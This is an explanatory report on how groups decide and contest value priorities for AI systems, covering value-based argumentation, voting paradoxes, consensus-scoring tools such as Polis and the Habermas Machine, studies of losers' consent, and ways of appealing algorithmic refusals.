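### The diabetic who takes another's insulin

Bench-Capon takes an example from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. To avoid a coma, he enters the house of Carla, another diabetic, while she is out and uses some of her insulin. The first argument is that Hal may do this to save his life. The second is that it infringes Carla's property rights, and the third is that it does not if he compensates her. The second argument attacks the first, and the third attacks the second, so every audience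 should accept that Hal may take the insulin and should pay for it.

George Christie, another legal theorist, adds that Hal should be allowed to take the insulin even if he is too poor to pay, because nobody should die of poverty. This argument promotes life and attacks the one about compensation. People who value property more than life can reject it and insist on payment. People who value life more drop the demand for payment. They must accept that Hal infringed Carla's rights, but they still think he was justified, because the objection from property is too weak to defeat an argument from life. Both groups agree that Hal may take the insulin. On Dung's graph, with no values, the argument about poverty would defeat the one about compensation, the objection from property would stand, and nobody could defend taking the insulin.

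Someone could also object that Hal is endangering Carla's life. This objection is based on the value of life, so people cannot dismiss it just by ranking life above property. If Carla has plenty of insulin, the objection fails for everyone. If nobody knows how much she has, a determined opponent can assume she has too little and refuse to be persuaded. Bench-Capon therefore recommends settling disputed facts before using arguments about values to persuade people.

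### Combining the norms of several stakeholders

A device in someone's home may have to act before a committee can meet to discuss its graph. *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) presents a design for a software component for such devices. Each stakeholder, such as the manufacturer, the user or the state, supplies a set of norms in advance. These norms classify situations, impose obligations or allow exceptions.

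If the situation is not morally sensitive, the device follows its ordinary program. If all the stakeholders' norms recommend the same action, it takes that action. For example, a smart building that detects smoke in a hospital sounds the fire alarm if everyone's norms call for it. Otherwise the component tries three methods in order:

1. It builds arguments from each stakeholder's norms and checks whether the attacks between them already resolve the dilemma.
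2. It combines the stakeholders' norms, because together they may contain an answer that none has alone.
3. If both methods fail, it applies rules about which stakeholder takes priority in that context.

*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) describes an earlier design that ranks values instead of stakeholders. Its example is a house whose sensors detect a teenager smoking marijuana where this is illegal. The house can do nothing, tell the parents, or tell both the parents and the police. The law's norms support calling the police, the parents' norms support telling only the parents, and the manufacturer's norms protect customers' privacy. The teenager argues that medical use would not be illegal, but the house has observed that the use is recreational, which defeats this argument. Two preferred extensions remain, one in which the house calls the police and one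 in which it doesn't.

The 2019 design chooses between them by comparing the sets of values they promote. The example ranks legality first, followed by responsibility, privacy, autonomy, benefit to consumers and health. The design offers two rules for comparing sets. With a single ranking like this one, the "democratic" rule (which involves no voting) compares the most important value in each set, and the "elitist" rule compares the least important. Calling the police wins under the democratic rule because it promotes legality. Under the elitist rule the sets tie, because the least important value in both is health. Whether the house reports a teenager to the police can therefore depend on a technical choice that the family may never have heard of. That choice is also a value priority and belongs in the decision record.

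Someone also has to set the ranking. The 2019 paper suggests that certification authorities might do this, or that users could for less critical systems, such as those in homes. It leaves open how to decide the ranking, and how to treat stakeholders fairly when the last one to submit norms has seen everyone else's. The 2023 version adds that stakeholders have to foresee the morally sensitive situations, and that the arguments may still end in a tie.

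Jiminy makes disagreements easier to inspect, because each stakeholder's norms are written down and the system can show which argument defeated which. But the stakeholders never hear each other's reasons, so they have no chance to change their minds. Jiminy is therefore better suited to applying priorities that people have already deliberated about than to replacing deliberation.

### Rankings that people can argue about and change

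The graph can also include arguments about the ranking. Modgil and Bench-Capon illustrate this in *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation* with two weather forecasts. The BBC predicts sunshine and CNN predicts rain, so the two forecasts attack each other. One speaker says the BBC is more trustworthy. Another replies that statistics show CNN is more accurate, and that statistics are a better basis for comparison than instinct. These claims about which forecast to prefer are arguments too, but they attack the attacks between the forecasts. In the same way, someone at the employment service could argue that legality should come first because a court might overturn refusals that staff cannot explain. Others could then dispute that reason instead of stating a different ranking.

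Modgil and Bench-Capon also describe a dialogue game in which people's rankings of values emerge as they defend their arguments. A player who can defend an argument without ranking the values does not have to rank them. In the employment service, someone defending B could rely on C without saying whether legality outranks accuracy. This is useful on a divided committee, where someone who has publicly ranked two values may find it hard to back down.

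A ranking can also be right in one situation and wrong in another. *CAVA* (McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework in which values, facts and priorities can change with the context. Its example is a garden sprinkler with two values, keeping the garden watered and saving water. Designers link each value to something the system can measure, here whether the garden is watered and how much water the system uses. By default, watering takes priority, so the sprinkler comes on. The designers also write a context for rain, in which the garden gets watered anyway and watering no longer takes priority. The system then leaves the sprinkler off because that serves both values.

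The rain context prevails over the default because it is more specific, meaning that it has all the default's conditions and at least one more. Conflicts are harder to resolve when neither context is more specific. For example, an agency might put legality first whenever it refuses someone, and efficiency first whenever it has a backlog. A refusal during a backlog falls under both rules. CAVA does not allow two such contexts to be combined, so people would have to decide which rule prevails. McKinlay and colleagues list a software implementation as future work, so the framework has not yet been applied to a problem as complicated as running a welfare office.

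### Who draws the graph

Bench-Capon assumes that people in a dispute agree about which arguments to consider and which attack which. Real opponents often disagree about both, and small errors in the diagram can have large effects. Suppose the employment service's clerk draws an arrow from B to A but forgets the one from A to B. For people who put accuracy first, B's attack fails and nothing attacks B, so by the calculation they should accept both arguments. They would then favour using both the network and an interpretable model for the same job.

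Missing arguments are a bigger problem because the result doesn't show that anything is missing. Until somebody adds C, the graph shows an ordinary deadlock between accuracy and legality. It would look just as complete if nobody had suggested asking jobseekers about their own prospects. An agency should therefore publish its draft graph and let outsiders add arguments and arrows before it runs the calculation. Anyone who later appeals could also use the published graph to challenge a specific argument.

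People's values can affect which premises they are willing to use. Wallner, Wyner and Zurek (2024), in *Value-Based Reasoning in ASPIC+*, model this by having each party score statements against its values and set a minimum score for each value. A party will not argue from a statement that falls below any of its minimums, and asserts the opposite instead, so each party has its own graph. Some premises are exempt because everyone has to accept them. In practice, a facilitator would need to get the parties to agree on a list of these premises at the start, and they may dispute what belongs on it.

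Parties with different graphs can still agree, as one of Wallner and colleagues' examples shows. In the case of the Swedish tool, two officials might both conclude that the service should not rely on the network alone, even though each rejects the other's reason. One thinks the network's explanations are inadequate, and the other thinks its error rate is too high. Such agreement resembles the overlapping consensus that Gabriel describes, but it can be fragile. If the error rate improves, the official who objected to it may change sides, so the decision record should show both reasons and who held them.

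The rule of one value per argument is also too simple, since using an interpretable model might promote respect for jobseekers as well as legality. Researchers have tried letting an argument promote several values, so that an attack on it fails if one of its values outranks all of the attacking argument's values. Researchers have also tried measuring each argument's strength as a weighted sum over the values it promotes. This allows finer distinctions but brings back the disputes over scores and weights.

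Computation is a smaller obstacle than getting the arguments and arrows right. On a general Dung graph, checking whether an argument belongs to at least one preferred extension is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large graph. Bench-Capon's version is quick for any one ranking of the values, provided that no loop consists entirely of arguments for the same value. Finding out what every possible audience should accept may require checking every ranking, and there are 720 ways to rank six values and more than 3.6 million ways to rank ten. But a committee of 13 people has at most 13 rankings, which can be checked in moments.

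### Language models as drafters of arguments

Drawing a graph by hand takes time and training, but language models could do much of this work. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) proposes having a language model read the documents and draft the arguments and attacks. A separate program, which always gives the same answer for the same graph, then calculates which arguments are acceptable. Each argument links to the passage it came from, so readers can check whether the model invented it.

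People can also edit the draft. In one of the paper's examples, the graph supports prescribing a drug because a patient's symptoms match a condition that the drug treats well. A doctor adds that the patient has another condition that makes the drug unsafe. The program recalculates the whole graph and may then recommend avoiding the drug. Vasileiou and colleagues contrast this with tools that explain a model's decision after it is made, because the doctor's edit changes the reasoning that produces the decision.

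Splitting the work between the model and the program makes the last step reliable, but the result is only as good as the model's draft. If the model leaves out an argument or misreads a reply as an attack, the program will calculate correctly from a faulty draft. Links to the source text help people catch invented arguments, but they help much less with omissions, because an omitted argument has no link to check. Vasileiou and colleagues cite research in which models did well at separate steps of writing an argument but worse when they had to do the steps in sequence, because early mistakes carried over.

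The paper proposes future research and lists questions that nobody has answered well. Existing tests mostly measure separate tasks, such as extracting arguments from text, and don't show whether people and models together make better decisions than either would alone. Checking a model's draft might take longer than writing one from scratch. People may also trust a neat diagram too much. A sensible precaution for a public panel would be to have each participant confirm that the draft states their argument correctly, and to have someone other than the developer look for missing arguments.

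### Trials with people

Researchers have let users try some of these tools. Modgil describes Parmenides, a prototype website that sets out a policy proposal using the scheme for practical reasoning. Citizens can agree or disagree with challenges to the proposal's assumptions, so officials can see which step of the reasoning people reject. He also describes a program that guides clinicians through the arguments for and against giving a donated organ to a particular patient. Its developers found Walton's general questions too broad to help people write arguments, so they had to create more specific ones about medical treatment and safety. An agency choosing an AI system would probably also have to create specific questions, such as whether two accuracy figures come from the same test.

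There is less evidence for the Jiminy designs. The family in the 2019 paper's smart home is imaginary, and the paper lists realistic case studies as future work.

The most direct test of value-based argumentation is *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people’s assessment of argument strength*, which reports four experiments. In the first, 64 undergraduates in Argentina read a version of the insulin case. They said which values each argument promoted, ranked life against property, marked which arguments were incompatible, and chose the ones that won the debate. Across the experiments, people mostly accepted arguments that promoted values they held, whether or not they thought another argument defeated them. They often thought one argument promoted several values, and they brought in considerations that were not in the argument graph. They seldom accepted an argument under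 every ranking of the values, although in theory they should if the argument is objectively acceptable.

*Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks* reviews earlier experiments on Dung's theory. In one, answering an objection to an argument led people to accept the argument again, but less strongly than before the objection. In another, a significant share of people accepted arguments that conflicted with each other, perhaps partly because they wanted to seem impartial.

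The experimenters point out that they tested the theory as a description of how people reason, and that people do not always reason well, so these findings don't show that the theory is wrong about which positions people can defend. But a facilitator cannot assume that someone who puts accuracy first will give up the neural network once C is added to the graph. She has to show that person the result and ask whether they accept it. If they don't, they may have made a mistake or have an argument that nobody has written down yet.

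## How does a divided group reach a decision?

A group can map every argument and still have two or more positions that its members can defend, and more discussion may not settle the disagreement. *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* (List, 2017) reviews evidence from Deliberative Polls. In these polls, 130 to 350 randomly chosen people answer questions on a policy, read balanced briefing materials, deliberate for a weekend and answer the same questions again. They tend to be better informed afterwards, and many change their minds, but they don't normally become unanimous. Very few organisations rely on consensus alone, and the Quakers are the usual example of one that does.

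Waiting for consensus also favours whatever is already in place. If the city's housing panel had to agree unanimously on a new system, a single member who liked the old queue could keep it by refusing.

### Deliberate first, then vote

Herlitz and Sadek (2021), in *Social Choice, Nondeterminacy, and Public Reasoning*, propose a way to choose when independent criteria, such as priority for the worst-off or religious freedom, don't fully determine what to do. Society first uses the criteria to eliminate options, then deliberates in public to generate new reasons that can rank the rest. If people are still divided, they vote. De Fine Licht built the last phase of his procedure for public agencies on this proposal, and added his six conditions because Herlitz and Sadek don't say in detail what good deliberation requires.

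For example, the housing applicants who want to check their own points could persuade residents to commit their city to checkable scores. That would give the city a reason to choose the points system, although another city with a different history could reasonably choose the simpler model. Herlitz and Sadek think this shows how independent criteria can matter without making affected people's attitudes irrelevant.

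Deliberating before the vote can reveal a consideration that the officials should have included from the start. A critic could say that this is all the residents have done, and that may often be true, but it is still a reason to deliberate. The case is harder when half the residents commit themselves to checkable scores and the other half to accuracy, because deliberation has then produced two sets of reasons and only the vote decides between them.

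With two options, a simple majority vote is easy to defend. List gives three arguments for it:

1. It is the only rule that accepts every combination of votes, treats all voters equally, treats both options equally and responds positively to changes in votes. This result is called May's theorem.
2. If one option is correct, and the voters judge independently and are each more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is more reliable than any one of them. For example, 13 people who are each right 60% of the time will produce a correct majority about 77% of the time.
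3. It satisfies the largest number of people.

The second argument suits factual questions, such as whether a model will stay accurate next year. The third assumes everyone has an equal stake, which is doubtful when some voters are waiting for a home and others already have one. A panel could reserve seats for applicants or give their votes more weight.

### When majorities go round in circles

With three options, majority voting can fail to produce a winner. Suppose a panel of 30 is choosing between the most accurate system, the fairest and the most private. The panel contains three groups of ten.

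| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accurate | Fair | Private |
| 2 | Fair | Private | Accurate |
| 3 | Private | Accurate | Fair |

The accurate system beats the fair one by 20 votes to 10, because groups 1 and 3 prefer it. The fair system beats the private one by the same margin, with the votes of groups 1 and 2. But the private system also beats the accurate one by 20 to 10, with the votes of groups 2 and 3. Whichever system the panel picks, there is another that two-thirds of its members prefer. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who discovered it.

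Suppose the panel's majority votes form a cycle: accurate beats fair, fair beats private, and private beats accurate. Whoever sets the order of the votes can then choose the winner, because the option left out of the first vote always wins the second. For example, if the panel first votes on accurate against fair, accurate wins and then loses to private. A chair could therefore impose a value priority while appearing only to run the meeting.

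A better voting rule won't remove the problem entirely. The economist Kenneth Arrow listed five conditions that a good rule for combining rankings should meet. It should accept any set of individual rankings, produce a collective ranking without cycles, and respect unanimous preferences. It should also rank any two options using only people's preferences between those two, and it should not let one person dictate the result. Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. List concludes that no single rule is best and that the right compromise depends on the context.

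Deliberation can sometimes break a cycle without changing anyone's first choice. Suppose the private system uses the least personal data, the fair system uses more and the accurate system uses the most. Group 3 cares about privacy but puts the fair system last because its members believe it requires everyone's medical records. An engineer shows them that it doesn't, so they move it to second place. The fair system now beats the accurate one by 20 to 10, because group 3 has joined group 2, and it still beats the private one by the same margin.

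The cycle disappears because everyone now judges the systems by their place on the same line, from least data to most. Each person has a favourite point on the line and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked, and majority voting on them never produces a cycle.

Group 3 might also have a good reason for its original ranking, in which case honest discussion will not remove the cycle. Deliberation could even create a cycle by drawing attention to a value that people had not considered. List cites the political theorist David van Mill, who argued that open discussion may leave the problem unsolved, while rules strict enough to prevent it may take away the freedom and equality that make the result legitimate. For example, a facilitator who insists on discussing only data use would get a vote without a cycle by excluding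 people's other concerns.

The panel should therefore agree on its voting rule and a way to break ties before anyone knows the rankings. In the balanced example above, any rule that treats all voters and all systems equally has to declare a tie.

### Votes on reasons can conflict too

A committee that publishes its reasons faces a related problem. Suppose the 13 members of a Swedish committee agree that the employment service should use its neural network only if the network is accurate enough and its explanations are lawful.

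| Members | Accurate enough? | Explanations lawful? | Use the network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 9 to 4 | Yes, 9 to 4 | No, 8 to 5 |

Every member is consistent, but the committee has accepted both conditions for using the network and still rejected it. Moen, in *Collectivizing Public Reason*, points out that a group in this position fails to give a reason for its decision. He defends a deliberative procedure as the solution, partly because it gives members an incentive to share information. For example, the four who doubt the network's accuracy may know about a failed test.

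If discussion doesn't remove the inconsistency, the committee can vote on the two conditions and accept the conclusion they imply, which is to use the network. Or it can vote on the network directly, reject it, and record that the eight opponents had two different reasons. Since the two methods lead to opposite outcomes, the committee should choose between them in advance.

### Scoring agreement across groups

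A majority can also ignore a minority on every vote. Polis, an open-source website for large online consultations, ranks statements in a way that makes this harder. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how it works. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. The software places participants on a two-dimensional map according to their votes, and divides them into between two and five opinion groups. It then calculates a score for each statement, called group-aware consensus, by multiplying together one fraction for each group:

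(people in the group who agree + 1) ÷ (people in the group who voted + 2)

The added 1 and 2 make the fraction one-half when nobody in a group has voted, so a few early votes don't produce an extreme score. Suppose one group has 80 people, another has 20, and everyone votes on three statements.

| Statement | Agree in group of 80 | Agree in group of 20 | Agree overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
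| X | 76 | 4 | 80% | 0.21 |
| Y | 56 | 14 | 70% | 0.47 |
| Z | 78 | 19 | 97% | 0.88 |

X scores 77/82 × 5/22, or about 0.21. A simple majority vote would rank X above Y, but Polis ranks Y well ahead because most people in both groups agree with it. Winning over the last four members of the large group would only raise X's score to 0.22, so its supporters have to persuade the small group.

Small and colleagues say the score helps protect against a tyranny of the majority. But it protects a small group whether that group is weak or powerful. If the group of 20 were landlords and X were a proposal to give disabled applicants priority, the same score would protect the landlords.

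It also protects only the groups the software finds. Disabled applicants, for example, might be spread evenly across both opinion groups because they disagree about most of the other statements. Their objection to one statement would then barely affect its score. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) make this criticism more generally in *The Structure of Bridging*, arguing that a single division of the participants can miss other important ones.

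Blair and colleagues also show that the formula can score uneven support above equal support. Suppose there are groups of 70 and 30, and 60 people agree with a statement. Without the small corrections, the score is 0.36 if 60% of each group agrees, but 0.43 if everyone in the small group agrees and only 30 of the 70 do. Remesh, a similar platform, scores a statement by its approval rate in the least favourable group, so the even split scores higher, at 0.60 against 0.43. Choosing between these formulas means deciding what counts as broad support, so an agency should explain its choice in the decision record.

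Blair and colleagues suggest using each statement to divide participants into those who approve of it and those who don't. A statement scores well if it has support on both sides of many of these divisions. In one version, called pairwise disagreement, a statement's score depends on how much its supporters disagree with one another about the other statements. In tests on French presidential election data and Polis conversations, Blair and colleagues' scores were considerably more stable than Polis's when votes were missing.

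All these methods can reward bland statements, because the score measures only how widely people agree. Z might be "The city should treat applicants fairly", which commits nobody to anything. People can also agree with both "Protect applicants' privacy" and "Make the system as accurate as possible", and the city still won't know which to put first when they conflict. Small and colleagues mention a different tool, All Our Ideas, which shows people two statements and asks which they prefer. They think this is ideal when people like all the ideas but have different priorities, as they often do with values. A consultation on Polis could get closer to a value priority by including the trade-off in the statement, such as "I would accept two points less accuracy if applicants could check their own scores."

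### The Habermas Machine

Polis ranks statements that participants have already written. The Habermas Machine, which a team at Google DeepMind described in 2024, uses language models to write new ones. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain the process and reassess it:

1. Each participant writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
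2. One model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, based on that person's opinion.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings using an established method for ranked votes, as if the participants had held an election.
5. Participants see the leading drafts, rank them and write criticisms of the winner.
6. The system drafts revised statements in the same way. Participants rank these too, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

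In the 2024 experiments, this took groups of up to five people about 15 minutes per question. The training data came from 2,110 people in the UK, recruited through an online platform. They were fairly representative, except that too few were over 65.

Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than the human mediators' statements, and thought the machine's were more impartial. The machine wrote a statement in seconds, while the mediators took several minutes. Tests that removed parts of the system suggested that the simulated election contributed most to its success. Statements revised after criticism won more approval than the first versions, and groups were less divided afterwards. Opinions shifted similarly in a sample chosen to represent the UK population.

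The first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones gave minority views extra weight. That could help a minority with a strong objection, but it also shifted power between participants without anyone having decided that it should. Tessler and colleagues point out that designers can control part of this openly by choosing how to combine the rankings. The rules tested in an earlier version of the system ranged from equal weight for everyone to counting only the least satisfied person.

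The experiments are good evidence that the machine can find wording a small group will endorse. They are weaker evidence about deliberation, because participants never spoke to each other and encountered other people's views through the machine's drafts. The experiments also didn't test whether participants' opinions were based on accurate information, so a group could agree on something false.

The 2026 assessment is fairly cautious, considering that some of its authors built the system. It identifies several problems:

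- The second model may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English. Participants should be able to see and correct its predictions.
- Participants who learn how the system works may misstate their opinions to influence the result.
- Nobody knows whether people would take part in good faith if a real policy were at stake.
- In a large group, the statement with the most support might be short and say very little.

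To reach more people, Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine the statements from ten tables at a time, and then combine the ten results into one. Participants could inspect the statements at every level, which they could not easily do if a model summarised 1,000 opinions at once. But if 100 residents share a minority view and sit one to a table, and each table's statement leaves that view out, it disappears in the first round even though a tenth of the residents hold it. To prevent this, each table would need to pass on its disagreements as well as its common ground.

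Tessler and colleagues recommend treating the machine's statements as proposals that people can revise or reject. They also think the machine could describe a disagreement, in the form "the group agrees on X but disagrees on Y". This may be its most valuable use in a conflict over values. A housing panel might agree that applicants must be able to challenge their scores, and disagree only about how much accuracy to give up for that. The panel could then spend its remaining time on the accuracy question and vote on it.

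### Will the losing side accept the result?

Every vote on a real conflict leaves some people disappointed. Political scientists call these people's willingness to accept the result as legitimate "losers' consent." *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hearing about other people's experiences increases it.

They recruited 181 people in the United States through an online platform and randomly varied two parts of the process. Some participants first had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI system about their lives and their views on work. Some later saw an interactive chart of interviewees, arranged by their level of support for a proposal, as predicted by a language model. Those who saw the chart had to open three profiles, from people with low, medium and high predicted support, where they could read excerpts and listen to recordings.

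| | Saw the chart | Did not see the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Had the interview | 42 | 48 |
| No interview | 44 | 47 |

Participants voted on three proposals: a minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring decisions, and a strong preference for domestic workers over foreign ones. The researchers then told each participant that the decision had gone against their vote.

Among people who had not been interviewed, the chart produced large increases in trust in the decision (0.71 standard deviations) and understanding of how the group had reached it (0.77). It increased willingness to comply by less (0.34), and that effect was less certain. The chart had no clear effect on support for the policies, so it seems to have made losing more acceptable without persuading people that they were wrong. It also didn't consistently make them want to talk to the other participants.

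The interview made people feel more heard, but it also weakened the chart's effect on trust by 0.53 standard deviations, leaving an effect of only about 0.18 for people who had been interviewed. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants reacted worse when they lost because they had invested more in the process. If that is right, it matters for mini-publics, whose members may give up several weekends. In a follow-up interview, one participant said of a proposal that had passed, "they must have listened", but would not have felt heard if it had failed.

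The comparison also gave the chart an advantage, because people who didn't see it learned little more than the result. A page of written reasons might have worked as well as the chart. The participants had no stake in the decisions, since none of the decisions would take effect.

To make the results believable, the study's researchers chose which profiles each person saw, so that the average predicted support matched the outcome they had fixed in advance. Supporters of a higher minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw the reverse. People trusted the process more after seeing these arranged selections. This is troubling because an agency could do the same to defend a bad decision, so high trust among the losers does not show that a procedure was fair. If an agency uses such a display, outsiders should be able to check how it selected the profiles.

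### Which development decisions people can vote on

A single vote on a finished AI system comes too late to affect most of the choices that shaped it. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) goes through the decisions in the development process and matches them to problems in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual views into a group decision.

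| Stage | What stakeholders could decide | How they could combine their views |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising the use | Whether to allow the system, and what tests it must pass | Vote for a short list of tests, and take the median of the proposed limits |
| Collecting data | Which kinds of data to use, and in what proportions | Set the proportions from people's stated preferences, and let them exclude kinds they consider harmful |
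| Labelling data | Which label fits each example | Vote on one label, or record how opinion was divided |
| Choosing and training the model | Which workable design and objective to use | Vote among the designs that can do the task, or let groups veto some of them |
| Fine-tuning | Which principles go into a model constitution | Vote for a set of principles that represents different groups |
| Deploying the system | Whether it has passed the agreed tests | Make an explicit collective decision |
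| Running the system | Which sources it consults and how it handles conflicting principles | Agree on general rules beforehand, since nobody can vote on every answer |

The median is useful for setting limits because extreme proposals have little effect on it. Suppose five people propose limits of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 20 percentage points on the gap in error rates between groups. The average is 6.2 and the median is 3. If the last person raises their proposal to 100, the average rises to 22.2, but the median is still 3.

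Labelling training data involves decisions about values, though these are easy to overlook. If six people think a comment is abusive and four don't, a majority vote produces the label "abusive", which leaves out the disagreement. A "soft label" records the 60–40 split instead. Bachmann and colleagues cite studies in which soft labels also improved the model's predictions.

Vetoes give minorities some control when only one option can win. Under a proportional veto, a larger group can rule out more options. If a panel were choosing between ten designs, a quarter of its members could block about two. This could prevent the outcome the group considers worst, though it would not secure the group's favourite design.

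Bachmann and colleagues also consider fairness over time. If 60% of a panel votes together on ten decisions, that majority can win all ten, even though each vote is fair by itself. A proportional approach would give the other 40% influence over about four of them. The panel should probably not share out decisions about basic rights this way, because winning on data sources does not compensate a group for losing its right of appeal.

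The framework is conceptual, and it is useful because it shows how early people could have a say. Bachmann and colleagues recognise that participants may need deliberation and expert advice before they can form useful preferences, and that developers can easily use technical requirements as an excuse to disregard what participants want. They also argue that voting theory could improve efforts such as Collective Constitutional AI, which used public input to write a constitution for an AI model but did not formally guarantee fair representation.

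### Recording dissent

Whatever method a group uses, its published result can make it look more united than it was. "The panel recommends the points system" would be true after a vote of 40 to 0 or 21 to 19. Publishing the vote count corrects that impression, but it doesn't explain why 19 people objected.

Polis produces some of this information automatically. It compares how likely people inside and outside a group are to cast a particular vote on a statement. If everyone who didn't agree with statement X disagreed with it, members of the small group were about 13 times as likely to disagree with X as members of the large one. X is a poor candidate for common ground but good evidence of what the small group objects to. *Opinion Groups*, a guide from the Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, explains that participants can read each group's representative statements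 to see what people who think differently tend to believe.

These statements show what people reject but not necessarily why, so a divided panel should also publish a minority report. The dissenters should write it or approve the final text, since the majority has an interest in making the dissenters' case sound weak. The majority can then publish a reply beside the report.

Before it announces the result, a panel can also ask its members which option they support and whether they consider the process fair. Tessler and colleagues use the term "meta-consensus" for cases where people still disagree about the content of an outcome but agree that it is legitimate. Asking beforehand matters because people's opinion of a process can depend on whether they won, as the participant in the losers' consent study admitted. Suppose 19 members of the housing panel oppose the points system. If 17 of them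 think the process was fair, the city has a disagreement about values, but if only 3 do, it has a problem with its procedure.

The most useful minority reports also state what would show that the majority was wrong. The 19 dissenters might predict that the points system will put more than one family in twenty in the wrong place in the queue. The city can record the prediction, check it after a year, and reopen the decision if it proves correct.

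## How can a priority be challenged after it is set?

The housing panel's dissenters can ask the city to reopen the decision if their prediction comes true. But most people an AI system affects never sat on a panel, and they often discover a value priority only when it works against them. They may then complain about an output, such as "you wrongly refused me", or about the priority behind it, such as "accuracy should not outrank explanation here", and they can be right about one and wrong about the other.

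Suppose, with invented figures and a simplified rule, that the Swedish employment service offers a place on its programme to anyone whose estimated risk of still being unemployed in six months is above 50%. The agency records that it chose a neural network over a more explainable model because the network was two points more accurate. The network estimates one jobseeker's risk at 42%, so the agency refuses her a place. If her true risk is 60%, the agency can correct the mistake without changing any priority. If 42% is right, the tool made no mistake about her, but she can still challenge the priorities by arguing that the cut-off should be 40%, or that nobody should lose a place because of a number that staff cannot explain.

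The two complaints need different procedures. The agency could handle them like this, again with invented deadlines:

| | Challenging the refusal | Challenging the priority |
|---|---|---|
| Standing (who may complain) | The jobseeker herself | Anyone the tool affects, including caseworkers, future applicants and groups that represent them |
| Grounds | Her data are wrong, the model is unreliable for people like her, or it missed something important | The agency gave explanation too little weight, or new evidence undermines its reasons |
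| Reviewer | A caseworker who did not handle her case and can overrule the tool | The committee that set the priority, with an outside body checking that it answers |
| Deadline | She has six weeks to complain, and the agency has two weeks to reply | She can complain at any time, and the committee has three months to reply |
| Remedy | A place on the programme | A new cut-off, a different model, or a written refusal with reasons |
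| Effect on later cases | None, unless somebody looks for the same error elsewhere | The new rule covers all later decisions, and the agency rechecks recent refusals |

A person refused a place on a programme may need to challenge both the refusal and the priority behind it. A place is no use to her if it arrives after a three-month review of the priority. But an agency that only hears complaints about refusals can keep a bad priority for years, because it can give places to the people who complain most effectively and let everyone else's refusals stand. The agency should therefore record the grounds of each complaint and review the priority when the same ground keeps coming up.

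### Why an explanation does not overturn a refusal

Many researchers have assumed that people could contest a decision if they had an explanation of it. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that the usual explanations are too weak for this. They distinguish three decisions, which for the jobseeker would be:

1. The decision that fits the facts: she gets a place if she will in fact still be unemployed.
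2. The decision that the data warrant: she gets a place if her true risk, given correct data about her, is above the cut-off.
3. The decision the system makes: she gets a place if the model's estimate, from the data on file, is above the cut-off.

She has grounds to contest the third if it differs from the first or the second. The second and third use the same cut-off, so in making this challenge she accepts the agency's priority and holds the agency to it. Freiesleben and colleagues recognise that choosing a cut-off is an ethical decision, but deliberately do not address challenges to that decision.

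Three common methods explain a model's decision in different ways. A counterfactual explanation describes a very similar person who would have got the opposite decision. LIME, which the Swedish agency uses, estimates which factors pushed the result up or down. An "anchor" is a set of facts that is enough to keep the decision the same for nearly all similar people. Explanations from any of these methods can clash with common sense. For example, LIME might show that asking for a larger loan improved an applicant's chances, when most people would expect the reverse.

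Even if common sense is right, its conflict with the model only proves that the model is wrong about someone similar to the applicant. The model may be wrong about people who ask for slightly more money and still be right about this applicant. Nearly every model is wrong somewhere, so such an error gives a lender little reason to reverse the decision. Common sense can also be wrong, since a lender can properly treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, and a very high income sometimes goes with unstable self-employment.

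Freiesleben and colleagues identify three better kinds of evidence. The simplest is an error in the data. If the jobseeker's file lists a job she never held, she could ask the agency to rerun the model without it. If her estimate then rises to 56%, the agency has to reverse the refusal or doubt its model. People can do this only if they can see their data and test the model with different inputs. An agency that fears manipulation could limit the number of tests.

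The second kind is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the agency trains 100 networks that perform equally well and differ only in details such as their random starting points. If 65 refuse the jobseeker and 35 accept her, at least 35 must be wrong, whichever answer is right. Unless the agency has a reason to trust the network it happened to pick, the chance that its decision was wrong is at least about 35%. This bound can never exceed 50%, because it is the smaller of the two shares, so disagreement can show that a refusal was close to arbitrary but not that it was probably wrong. That seems a good reason for a person to review the case, but not for reversing the decision automatically.

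The third kind is evidence the model did not use, such as the closure of the only local employer in the jobseeker's trade. A student whom software flags for cheating might produce earlier drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that extra information does not cause an ideal predictor to make more mistakes on average, which supports a duty to listen. But the agency has no model that includes the closure, so the jobseeker has to persuade a person that it matters, which will favour people who are good at making a case.

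All this costs money, and companies may object to revealing how their models behave. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that an organisation that cannot give people the means to contest a decision should perhaps not automate it. They also assume that both sides want the correct answer. But a lender that profits from refusing certain customers would have little interest in finding its own errors, and Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who should supply evidence or mediate in such cases.

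### What designers can learn from a complaint

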